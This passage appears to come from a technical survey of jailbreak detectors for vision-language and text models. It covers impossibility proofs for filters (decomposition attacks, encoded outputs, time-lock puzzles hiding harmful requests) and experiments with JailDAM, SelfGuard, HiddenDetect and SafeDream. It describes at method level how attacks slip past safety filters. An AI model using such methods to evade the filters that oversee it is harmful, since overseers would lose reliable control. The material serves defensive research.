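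The paper also describes the attacker's path as a kind of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Such a path has no well-defined velocity, so the derivatives in the proof would not exist. In a space with many dimensions, a random walk that starts near the average usually moves away from it in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After one to four steps, its distances would be roughly 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so a typical attacker would decelerate, with accelerations of about −0.10 and −0.05.

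If the embeddings are bounded, as they are when an encoder scales them all to the same length, a conversation cannot keep accelerating by more than a fixed amount every turn forever. A conversation that starts at rest at a distance of 1 and accelerates by 0.5 every turn reaches a distance of 28.5 after ten turns and 106 after twenty, and eventually exceeds any maximum. A short attack could still accelerate throughout, but only experiments can show whether real attacks do.

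The theorem does not rule out false alarms for harmless users either, because it describes where their acceleration ends up, and the alarm can fire at any turn before then. In the previous section's example of a harmless change of subject, TRIAD ends the session at the initial jump, before the acceleration turns negative.

You also cites a finding that fits poorly with the theorem. *Time-to-Inconsistency*, a 2026 survival analysis of text conversations, found that gradual drift in meaning lowered the risk of failure, while abrupt changes between prompts raised it. You objects that the study relied only on surface features of text. But if the pattern also held for image-and-text attacks, TRIAD's measurements would respond more to sudden jumps than to the slow escalation it is meant to catch.

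### The paper's remedies

The paper acknowledges several practical weaknesses and proposes a remedy for each. One is that a single average cannot represent all ordinary conversation, which falls into clusters such as cooking, programming and travel. According to the paper, using a single average would probably cause many false alarms when users change the subject. The proposed remedy is a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each cluster its own average and covariance matrix and measures the distance to the most suitable cluster.

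This would answer part of the objection about harmless changes of subject. If the new subject had its own cluster, the distances might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, with no acceleration. It would not help users whose subject was missing from the reference data. It would also make the acceleration harder to interpret, because consecutive distances may be measured from different averages. If an attack's distance from one cluster's average rises from 2 to 3, and the next turn is at a distance of 1 from another's, the acceleration is 1 − 6 + 2 = −3, even if the attack is still progressing.

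Another remedy addresses an attacker who behaves well for a long time and then suddenly makes a harmful request. You worries that the safe history would suppress the alarm and proposes adding an accelerated failure time model, in which covariates stretch or shrink the expected time to failure. The algorithm as written hardly needs this, because the safe history affects only the running belief, which the alarm does not use, and a sudden jump raises the hazard immediately. The proposed version uses the Weibull distribution, and when the covariates stay fixed, a Weibull accelerated failure time model is also a proportional hazards model. That is the same broad type as the Cox model it is supposed to supplement, so it is unclear what the addition would change.

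The paper's full checks at intervals answer the objection that the trigger may never fire, but they would rarely supply the three consecutive distances needed to calculate acceleration. If TRIAD checked each turn at random with 10 percent probability, the chance of checking three in a row during a ten-turn attack would be below 1 percent. Storing the earlier embeddings and calculating the missing distances afterward would solve that problem, but an attack that progressed at a steady rate would still have zero acceleration.

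None of these remedies repairs the proofs of the two theorems.

### Learning only from ordinary data

A faulty proof about one detector doesn't settle whether a better detector could have a guarantee. Part of TRIAD learns what ordinary conversations look like and treats anything else as suspicious, which is a form of what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector can learn to do this without seeing any of the unfamiliar data.

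By their standard for success, as the number of ordinary examples grows, the detector's expected error must approach the lowest error any detector of its type could achieve. The error must fall toward that level at a rate that holds for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar data under consideration.

The task is impossible by this standard if ordinary and unfamiliar data overlap in any of the combinations, at least for any type of detector that could handle either kind of data perfectly on its own. This is because the best decision about an overlapping input depends on how common attacks are, and a detector cannot learn that from examples of ordinary data. Suppose one kind of message makes up 10 percent of ordinary messages and 50 percent of attack messages. If attacks are 1 percent of traffic, flagging all such messages misclassifies 9.9 percent of traffic, and ignoring them misclassifies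 0.5 percent. If attacks are half of traffic, flagging them misclassifies 5 percent and ignoring them misclassifies 25 percent. Flagging is the better policy when attacks exceed one sixth of traffic.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on the error rate. If α is the share of unfamiliar data, a detector's overall error is

R_α = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

R_in is a detector's error on ordinary data, and R_out is its error on unfamiliar data. The overall error is a weighted sum of the two, with weights set by α. A detector that flags nothing makes R_in zero, and one that flags everything makes R_out zero, so the weighted sum of the two separate minimums is zero for every α. Learning is possible only if the lowest overall error is also zero, which no single detector can achieve when ordinary and unfamiliar data overlap.

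Attacks that begin like ordinary conversations, as in the cliff example, create this kind of overlap in their early turns, but the full conversations might not overlap. Whether the theorem's condition applies can therefore depend on how much of a conversation the detector receives.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, learning can still fail for types of detector with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a classifier's flexibility. A finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where the training data include labeled examples of every category. Here, the training data include only ordinary examples, and nothing in a finite sample shows whether the gaps between them contain more ordinary data or something unfamiliar.

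*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows similar impossibilities for AUROC. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, these results can't come only from not knowing that proportion. Suppose one kind of attack resembles ordinary questions about chemistry, and another resembles ordinary questions about computer security. To rank the first kind as well as possible, a detector must treat chemistry questions as relatively suspicious, but the second kind requires a different ranking. Training on ordinary data doesn't show the detector which kind to expect.

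Detection can be learned in some cases. When ordinary and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Computers store embeddings with limited precision, so the number is finite, but it is far too large for this result to help much in practice. Fang and colleagues also argue that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different situations and not expecting a universal one.

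Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker standard, under which the learning method must still reach the required accuracy eventually, but nobody has to know in advance how many examples it will need. They showed that even this standard is impossible to meet if the only assumption is that ordinary and unfamiliar data do not overlap, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Meeting the standard becomes possible if the two kinds of data are at least a distance τ apart.

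If every unfamiliar input is more than distance τ from all ordinary inputs, a detector can accept anything within τ of an ordinary example it has seen and flag everything else. It never misses an attack that meets this condition, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more ordinary examples. If all the ordinary data also lie within a region of known size, the maximum number of examples needed can be calculated in advance.

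That limit can be enormous. Suppose ordinary embeddings filled a space of 1,280 coordinates, and each coordinate's range were split in half. A detector that needed one example for every combination of halves would need about 10³⁸⁵ examples. Real embeddings occupy a much smaller part of the space, which is one reason practical detectors can work. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may also succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties, and because the methods face average samples instead of the worst possible ones.

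However, attackers may not leave this gap. They design multi-turn attacks to keep each turn close to ordinary messages, and an attacker who knows the detector can try to move closer still. There may be a gap between whole conversations even when there is none between single turns, but neither theory shows whether this is true of real attacks.

### Harmful requests made of permissible parts

Even a filter that learned its task perfectly might not have enough information to stop an attack. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied requests that a user divides into parts, each of which is permissible on its own. They write a forbidden text w as

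w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n)

The parts e_1 to e_n are permissible answers, and S is the structure that combines them. If the user asks for each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time may correctly approve every answer, and the user can still assemble the forbidden text. Classifying the individual answers more accurately would not help, because each approval was already correct.

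The argument assumes that the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Taken to an extreme, it would apply even to individual letters. Anyone can build a forbidden text from letters, but only if they already know the text, so a model that supplies the letters gives no real help. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the practical danger has to be assessed case by case. The argument also applies only to filters that cannot see all the parts together.

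A system that monitors several conversations at once would have to know which ones to connect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that requests alone do not reveal whether separate accounts pool their answers. They also proved that a monitor can protect against such attacks without blocking many ordinary users only if it can reliably recognize which requests belong together.

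A defense can also limit how much forbidden information an attacker gains from a given number of questions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) bounds the expected amount, and this bound would cover combinations of answers that nobody has thought of. The defense works partly by making answers less informative, which also makes the model less useful to harmless users, because the same facts can serve good and bad purposes.

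In a separate argument about disguised answers, Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can follow instructions to encode its output in any reversible way, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Any harmless-looking text might then be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that has to block every text that could be forbidden under some code must block everything or nothing. This result applies to filters that check only the output, not to filters that also check the instructions or the model's hidden states.

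### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter usually has to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference alone can make a filter fail. They constructed a theoretical model that can recover harmful instructions hidden in prompts, even though no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones.

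The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its creator can do quickly but that takes everyone else a long time. The standard example is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with r, then square the result and take the remainder t times in sequence.

For example, with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and get the answer from 2^4 = 16. This shortcut remains quick with primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, while the slow method can take as long as the creator wants.

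In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a faster filter doesn't. If the cryptographic assumption is correct, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from any other.

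Ball and colleagues also proved versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or in which the model has a public key. In both, attacks can defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers essentially every practical computation, even if the filter is slower than the model. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, in an artificial setting where recognizing harm is itself a hard calculation.

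These results prove that certain models exist. They do not show that ChatGPT or any other real model decodes prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues call their model's behavior contrived, but argue that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, such as the flaw that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorems also do not cover filters with access to the model's internals. This is a reason to study detectors that read hidden states, but it does not guarantee that such detectors work.

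A different result applies to images with small, calculated changes to their pixels. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that reliably handles changes up to size ε could be used to build a classifier that withstands changes up to size ε/2. Given a suspicious image, the classifier would search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label. The unaltered original is one of these images. All the others are within ε of the original, so a reliable detector would accept any of them only if its label were correct.

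The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result still gives reason to be suspicious of any claim to have a very robust detector, because researchers had tried for years to build robust classifiers with limited success. When Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. The result has little bearing on images whose harmful content is plainly visible, or on harm that arises only from the combination of an image and a question.

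### From the worst case to ordinary use

These impossibility results rule out a detector that succeeds in every case covered by the results' assumptions, but they do not show how often a particular detector fails in use. Similarly, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, yet antivirus software still catches many viruses.

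Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that could produce any finite text and a policy that forbids some of those texts. They show that an error-free filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a certain harmful action is not, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will perform that action. If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors.

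Undecidability does not force a filter to have a high average error, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. For any distribution of a service's outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99 percent of them. A filter could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block less than 1 percent of outputs. The argument does not show how to build this filter. Nobody could write out such a list for a real language model, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm could sort every possible list correctly.

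Real models also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. If the harm is an action that software can observe and stop, such as deleting a file, perfect enforcement can be simple. A monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it, without predicting anything from the program's text.

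A low average error is less reassuring against attackers, who look for the inputs on which a filter fails. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an answer causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of those succeed, the service gives out 50 harmful answers per million uses, even if the filter is almost always right about everyone else. Ordinary traffic does not reveal σ, so measuring it requires stress tests by people trying to get past the filter.

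## Experiments with image-and-text detectors trained without attacks

Only experiments can show how well a detector built from harmless examples will handle the attacks people actually use. The experiments below all use single prompts, usually one picture with one piece of text, so they don't test whether a detector can give early warning or follow a risk that builds up over several turns.

Like TRIAD, these detectors learn what ordinary inputs look like and flag inputs that differ. Most use an autoencoder instead of the Mahalanobis distance. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original. If it trains only on ordinary inputs, it learns to rebuild similar lists and usually does worse on others. The difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

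These detectors were trained without jailbreaks, but all of them use some other information about harm, whether a list of dangerous topics, the words models use when they refuse, or plain harmful requests.

### A list of harmful concepts

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, started from written rules about harmful content. From these rules, GPT-4o produced about 40 short phrases for each kind of harm, such as "data breaches" for violations of privacy. JailDAM uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable embeddings, to measure how closely an input matches each phrase:

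z = softmax(e · Pᵀ / √d)

Here e is the embedding of the text or the picture, P is the table of embedded phrases, and d is the number of coordinates. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. An autoencoder learns the patterns of weights that harmless inputs produce. A harmful request should produce a different pattern, which the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

JailDAM keeps the phrases in a memory that it updates during use. When one phrase's weight passes a threshold, JailDAM replaces the least-used phrase with the part of the input's embedding that the best-matching phrases do not account for. The update is meant to cover harmful content that the original list missed.

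The test set contained 528 jailbreaks from three collections (MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K) and 218 harmless questions from MM-Vet, a benchmark normally used to measure vision-language models' capabilities. JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best of the other detectors. In a separate comparison, switching off its memory updates lowered AUROC from 0.947 to 0.904 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.945 to 0.838 on FigStep and from 0.873 to 0.853 on JailBreakV-28K.

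The benefit of the updates may be smaller in practice. Attacks made up 71 percent of the test inputs, so many of the updates probably came from attacks. On a real service, where attacks are rare, most updates would come from harmless inputs that touch on a sensitive subject. The attacks also become less novel as the test goes on, because earlier attacks have changed the memory that JailDAM uses to judge later ones.

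### Warning signs inside the model

JailDAM needs no access to the model it protects. Other detectors read the model's hidden states, where signs that an input is harmful may remain even if the model complies. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compares those states with a direction associated with refusal and needs no training. In one analysis of LLaVA, the hidden states for harmful inputs had shifted toward refusal by the tenth layer and differed most from those for harmless inputs at layers 22 to 24. But in the final layer, many harmful inputs had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

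Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used small classifiers to extract this information from each layer. For layer l, with hidden state e_l, the classifier calculates the probability that the input is unsafe:

C_l = sigmoid(w_l · e_l + b_l)

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w_l and the constant b_l. The training data were only 100 pairs of inputs, each with one harmless question and one undisguised harmful request. An image generator made the pictures for both, so the classifiers could not separate harmless from harmful inputs by telling photographs from artificial images.

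The method discards layers where the classifier's accuracy is below 90 percent and lists the probabilities from the remaining layers. An autoencoder then trains on the lists from 320 harmless inputs. In an invented example, an attack produces the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 in three layers, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.42. A harmless input with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, rebuilt as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has an error of 0.01.

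Liang and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks that were absent from its training data:

- MML encodes the request so that the model has to use the text and the picture together to recover it.
- JOOD transforms inputs so that they no longer resemble those in the model's safety training.
- HADES combines specially constructed images with changes to their pixels.
- VAJM calculates changes to the pixels alone.
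- UMK calculates changes to the pixels and adds a calculated piece of text.

They ran the test on three open models and found an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every combination of attack and model. The table shows each detector's lowest AUROC across the attacks. GradSafe, a comparison detector, uses gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its parameters.

| Model | Learning to Detect | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
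|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.9997 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.337 | 0.903 |
| CogVLM | 0.9998 | 0.886 | 0.452 |

On LLaVA, GradSafe separated MML attacks from harmless inputs perfectly but did much worse than guessing on UMK attacks, so its average of 0.73 is a poor guide to either result.

Liang and colleagues also tested their detector without the per-layer classifiers, giving the autoencoder the raw hidden states instead. The average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model, and harmless inputs were often harder to reconstruct than attacks. Most of the detector's success therefore depended on the 100 labeled harmful requests, from which it learned which differences matter. TRIAD measures distance in raw embeddings without using labeled harmful examples. Although its method and inputs differ from the autoencoder's, this result is a reason to doubt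 that departures from ordinary data indicate harm by themselves.

### Artificial departures from harmless inputs

A developer can also create departures from harmless data and train a detector to recognize them. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this by altering harmless pairs of pictures and questions in three ways.

SelfGuard trains on pictures and questions altered in three ways. The first breaks the match between picture and text, for example by swapping questions between pictures, replacing an object named in the question or covering half the picture. The second inserts a harmful concept by adding a short description to the question and printing a related phrase on the picture. The third changes the format by adding a role-play instruction to the question and an irrelevant harmless phrase to the picture. SelfGuard also trains on paraphrased questions and cropped pictures,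 which it should treat as ordinary.

SelfGuard calculates a score for each kind of departure from CLIP embeddings. The mismatch score comes from a classifier, and the concept score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder like JailDAM's. The format score depends on whether the input is closer to harmless rewordings or to the altered versions. A weighted sum combines them, with weights set during training:

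E = α · S_mismatch + β · S_format + γ · S_concept

On the three collections of attacks used to test JailDAM, SelfGuard reached AUROCs of 0.977, 0.977 and 0.982. Jing and colleagues also tested the scores separately and in combination:

| Scores used | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| Concepts only | 0.914 | 0.782 | 0.846 |
| Format only | 0.854 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
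| Mismatch and concepts | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.982 |

The full detector does better than any part of it on all three collections, so the scores complement each other. The strong result for mismatch is surprising because that score doesn't measure harm. A picture may not fit its question because of an attack, or because someone attached the wrong photograph by mistake. Mismatch can separate attacks from harmless inputs this well only if the harmless test questions nearly always fit their pictures and the attacks often don't.

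The concept score contains information about known harms. GPT-4o wrote descriptions for 13 kinds of harm, following the categories used for JailDAM. When Jing and colleagues cut the list to one kind, AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.736, which is still better than guessing, but coverage evidently matters. They argue that an unlisted harm can still produce an abnormal pattern of weights. MM-SafetyBench also has 13 categories of harm, so it is a weak test of how SelfGuard would handle harms missing from its list.

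### Harmless inputs that look unusual

Jing and colleagues also tested unusual but innocent requests. They made MM-Vet questions longer, more complex or more like templates without making them harmful, and paired them with attacks from JailBreakV-28K:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 99.1% | 20.2% |
| HiddenDetect (13B model) | 89.4% | 26.6% |
| JailDAM | 99.5% | 34.9% |

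SelfGuard caught almost as many attacks as JailDAM with far fewer false alarms, but it still flagged one in five harmless inputs. If it flagged all harmless traffic at that rate and one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. The harmless test inputs were deliberately difficult, so ordinary questions should cause fewer false alarms, but a public service also receives many long, complicated and oddly formatted questions.

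Jing and colleagues chose the threshold for this test using 60 harmless inputs and 60 attacks from MM-SafetyBench. An operator with no examples of attacks would have to set it from harmless inputs alone and might get a different balance of false alarms and missed attacks.

Another test used harmless inputs that resemble the artificial departures in SelfGuard's training. SelfGuard flagged 3.7 percent of harmless questions that only loosely fitted their pictures, 6.9 percent of innocent role-play requests and 18.3 percent of harmless questions with words that sounded dangerous. JailDAM flagged 30.3, 33.9 and 81.7 percent of the same groups. The last figure illustrates a drawback of comparing inputs with a list of harmful concepts, because someone who asks how to prevent a crime may use many of the same words as someone who wants to commit it.

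### Detecting attacks or telling datasets apart

In all the main tests, the attacks and the harmless inputs came from different datasets. These datasets differ in question length, picture style and amount of printed text, so a detector could score well by recognizing which dataset an input came from. Suppose every attack picture contained printed text and only 10 percent of harmless pictures did. A detector that looked only for printed text would reach an AUROC of 0.95, counting ties as half, without checking whether the text was harmful.

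Nian and colleagues took all their harmless test questions from MM-Vet. *HiddenDetect* also compared FigStep attacks with MM-Vet questions in its analysis of hidden states. Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on MM-Vet and trained it on 239 questions added in a later version of the dataset. The two sets shared no questions, but the harmless test inputs still resembled the harmless training inputs in ways that the attacks did not.

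Liang and colleagues took their harmless training questions from GQA and those for the main test from SEED-Bench. Both datasets consist of questions about what a picture shows, whereas the harmful training requests asked for help with doing something. Classifiers trained on such data could learn to tell questions about pictures from requests for instructions, which would also separate SEED-Bench from many attacks.

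A second test replaced SEED-Bench with MM-Vet2, which has more varied tasks. The average AUROC across the five attacks fell from 0.9999 to between 0.968 and 0.982, depending on the model, and the lowest result for a single attack was 0.891. These scores are still high, so the detector was doing more than recognizing SEED-Bench. But on LLaVA, the average reconstruction error for harmless questions rose about elevenfold, from 0.0095 to 0.107, which means that MM-Vet2 questions registered as much more unusual than SEED-Bench questions.

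The choice of harmless questions matters even more when an operator has to set a threshold. On CogVLM, Liang and colleagues found that a threshold flagging 1 percent of SEED-Bench questions also caught every MML attack. When the harmless questions came from MM-Vet2 instead, the AUROC for the same attack and model was 0.891. The attacks all had similar scores, between 0.19 and 0.26, so a threshold low enough to catch half of them would flag roughly 11 percent of MM-Vet2 questions.

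The thresholds that Liang and colleagues recommend have the same problem. They set each threshold so that 90 percent of the harmless questions in a third dataset fell below it. Their results for LLaVA on SEED-Bench imply about 10 false alarms among 400 questions. On MM-Vet2, the average score of harmless questions was above the threshold for all three models. For LLaVA, the average was 0.107 and the threshold was 0.075. The false positive rate on MM-Vet2 must be much higher, although they do not report it.

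Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard with all four combinations of MM-Vet and SEED-Bench as the harmless training and test data, and took the attacks from JailBreakV-28K. AUROC ranged from 0.940 to 0.977. It was only 0.005 lower when SelfGuard was trained on MM-Vet and tested on SEED-Bench than when MM-Vet was used for both. SelfGuard evidently doesn't depend on one particular harmless dataset, but in all four combinations the attacks came from a different source than the harmless questions.

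The best way to remove this confound is to make harmless inputs look like attacks. FigStep attacks present a harmful instruction as text in a picture. Jing and colleagues printed 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a dataset designed to expose excessive refusals, in pictures of the same style. They then varied the fonts, sizes and colors in both sets and partly covered some of the text. The table compares AUROC on the altered FigStep attacks with two kinds of harmless input:

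| Detector | Ordinary MM-Vet questions | Harmless text in similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect (13B model) | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| HiddenDetect (7B model) | 0.810 | 0.170 |

The scores of JailDAM and the larger version of HiddenDetect fell almost to chance, and the smaller version's score fell far below it. Much of the detectors' apparent success on this attack came from distinguishing pictures of text from ordinary photographs. This is the clearest evidence that differences between datasets can inflate the scores.

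SelfGuard passed the test, but the two sets may still have differed in their typed instructions. Jing and colleagues gave every harmless picture the same typed instruction, to answer the question in the image, but do not mention using it with the attacks. If the attacks kept FigStep's own instruction, a detector could separate the sets from the typed text alone. The result is also hard to reconcile with SelfGuard's false positive rate of 18.3 percent on harmless questions that sound dangerous, since XSTest consists largely of such questions. Using the same typed instruction for both sets would show whether SelfGuard can separate them without this difference.

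On LLaVA, the reconstruction errors for MML, an encoded attack, all fell between 0.44 and 0.54, even though the requests covered many subjects. This narrow range suggests that the detector responds more to the encoding than to the request. A similar check, using harmless requests in the same encoding, would test this.

### How new the attacks were

None of these detectors was trained on jailbreaks, but whether an attack counts as coming from a new family, which is level 3 on the scale of novelty, depends on how closely it resembles the artificial departures and lists of concepts. SelfGuard was trained on pictures with harmful phrases printed on them, and FigStep also puts harmful text in pictures, so SelfGuard's FigStep result lies somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

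SelfGuard's test on pictures with calculated pixel changes is a better example of level 3, because its training included no pictures altered in that way. AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.999, depending on the size of the changes. Jing and colleagues also tested SelfGuard on SIUO, a dataset in which safe pictures and safe text combine into an unsafe request. Its AUROC there was 0.854, well below its other results but much better than JailDAM's 0.585. SIUO is the test closest to the cliff conversation, and the lower score fits what Palaskar and colleagues found about such combinations.

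The five attacks on Learning to Detect cover an unusually wide range. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks with images into five groups, according to whether they calculate changes from a model's internals and how they disguise the request. Each of the five attacks belongs to a different group. The range matters because a defense can work against one group and fail against another. When Jia and colleagues tested a filter called JailGuard on GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of an attack that rearranges and combines images from 23.0 to 3.1 percent, but it cut the success rate of MML only from 56.6 to 56.1 percent.

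A defense can also face an attack it was not designed for. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied attacks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example as evidence for one of them:

log-odds of the harmful mode = initial log-odds + sum of the evidence from the examples

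Suppose the harmful mode starts with a probability of 5 percent, which is a log-odds of −2.94. Four harmful examples that each add 1 raise the log-odds to 1.06, a probability of 74 percent. Two harmless examples that each subtract 1 then lower the log-odds to −0.94, or 28 percent. The defense uses this effect by adding harmless examples to prompts that a detector gives an intermediate risk score. It refuses prompts with high scores and leaves those with low scores unchanged.

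Zhang and colleagues trained this detector on 520 harmful requests written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless questions from a separate dataset, so it too might partly distinguish the datasets rather than harmful from harmless requests. They then tested the whole defense on FigStep, which contains none of the examples the defense was built to counteract. The table gives attack success rates in percent. AdaShield, included for comparison, adds a written safety instruction to the prompt.

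| Model | No defense | AdaShield | Zhang and colleagues' defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0 | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 11.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Kimi-VL | 17.5 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The defense reduced the success of FigStep, an unfamiliar attack, on all four models and lowered scores on standard tests of ability by no more than 0.6 points. On the two larger Qwen models, however, the safety instruction worked almost as well. It's also unclear how much of the reduction came from recognizing FigStep, because the results combine refusals with the effect of the added examples.

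Graded by what their training contained, the main tests reach these levels of novelty:

| Test | Related material in training | Level |
|---|---|---|
| JailDAM on three collections | Phrases for known harms, then earlier attacks through memory updates | 3 at first, lower later |
| Learning to Detect on five attacks | Plain harmful requests | 3 |
| SelfGuard on FigStep | Harmful phrases printed on pictures | 2 to 3 |
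| SelfGuard on pixel changes | No calculated pixel changes | 3 |
| SelfGuard on SIUO | Mismatched pictures and questions | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' defense on FigStep | Plain harmful requests | 3 |

None of these tests reaches level 4, which requires a conversation. Learning to Detect and SelfGuard leave adaptive attackers (level 5) to future work.

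## Experiments on early warning in text conversations

Researchers have studied early warning mainly in text-only conversations. The most direct attempt is SafeDream, which Yan and colleagues published in April 2026 along with their definition of the detection lead. Several other detectors carry evidence from turn to turn, but few of their developers measured whether the alarm came in time.

### How SafeDream works

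SafeDream runs alongside a language model, Qwen2.5-7B in the tests, without changing the model's parameters. After each user message and before the reply, SafeDream condenses the hidden state of the model's 19th layer from 3,584 numbers to 69. Five of these measure how far the hidden state points in directions that earlier research had linked to refusal. A small network learns from the training data how to extract the other 64. The 69 numbers form the "safety state", which another network converts into a risk score r between 0 and 1.

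A small Transformer, the type of network used to build language models, predicts the next safety state from the earlier ones and the user's messages. It has 1.2 million parameters, less than a five-thousandth as many as the language model, so it can quickly simulate many possible futures.

To add up weak evidence over several turns, SafeDream uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It first converts each risk score into log-odds, Λ = log(r / (1 − r)). These are zero when r is 0.5 and negative when the turn looks more likely harmless than harmful. The running total is

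G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ), with G(0) = 0

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so the total G rises whenever a turn looks riskier than usual. The maximum keeps G from falling below zero, so an attacker can't use a long innocent introduction to offset later risky turns. SafeDream raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold A.

In an invented example, κ is −2, the threshold is 4, and the log-odds over four turns are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5:

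| Turn | Risk score r | Log-odds Λ | Λ − κ | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The alarm comes at turn 3, before any single turn looks more likely harmful than not. A stateless detector that flagged turns with a risk score above 0.5 would not raise an alarm until turn 4. In a harmless conversation with log-odds of −2, −1, −3 and −2, the total would rise from 0 to 1 and then return to 0.

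When the total is below the threshold but close to it, SafeDream simulates what might happen next. It draws random user messages from the attacks in its training data and uses the small Transformer to predict the next three safety states. It does this eight times, then another eight times with messages from harmless conversations, and compares the average totals at the end:

V = average final G in the attack futures − average final G in the harmless futures

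A large V triggers an early alarm. If the ambiguous zone in the example started at 2, the simulation would run at turn 2. Average final totals of 8 and 1.5 would then give a V of 6.5, and SafeDream could raise the alarm a turn earlier. V measures how much an attack would increase the risk from this point on. This depends on the model's state as well as the user's intentions, so a harmless user whose conversation has left the model vulnerable could also set off the alarm.

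### When CUSUM is optimal

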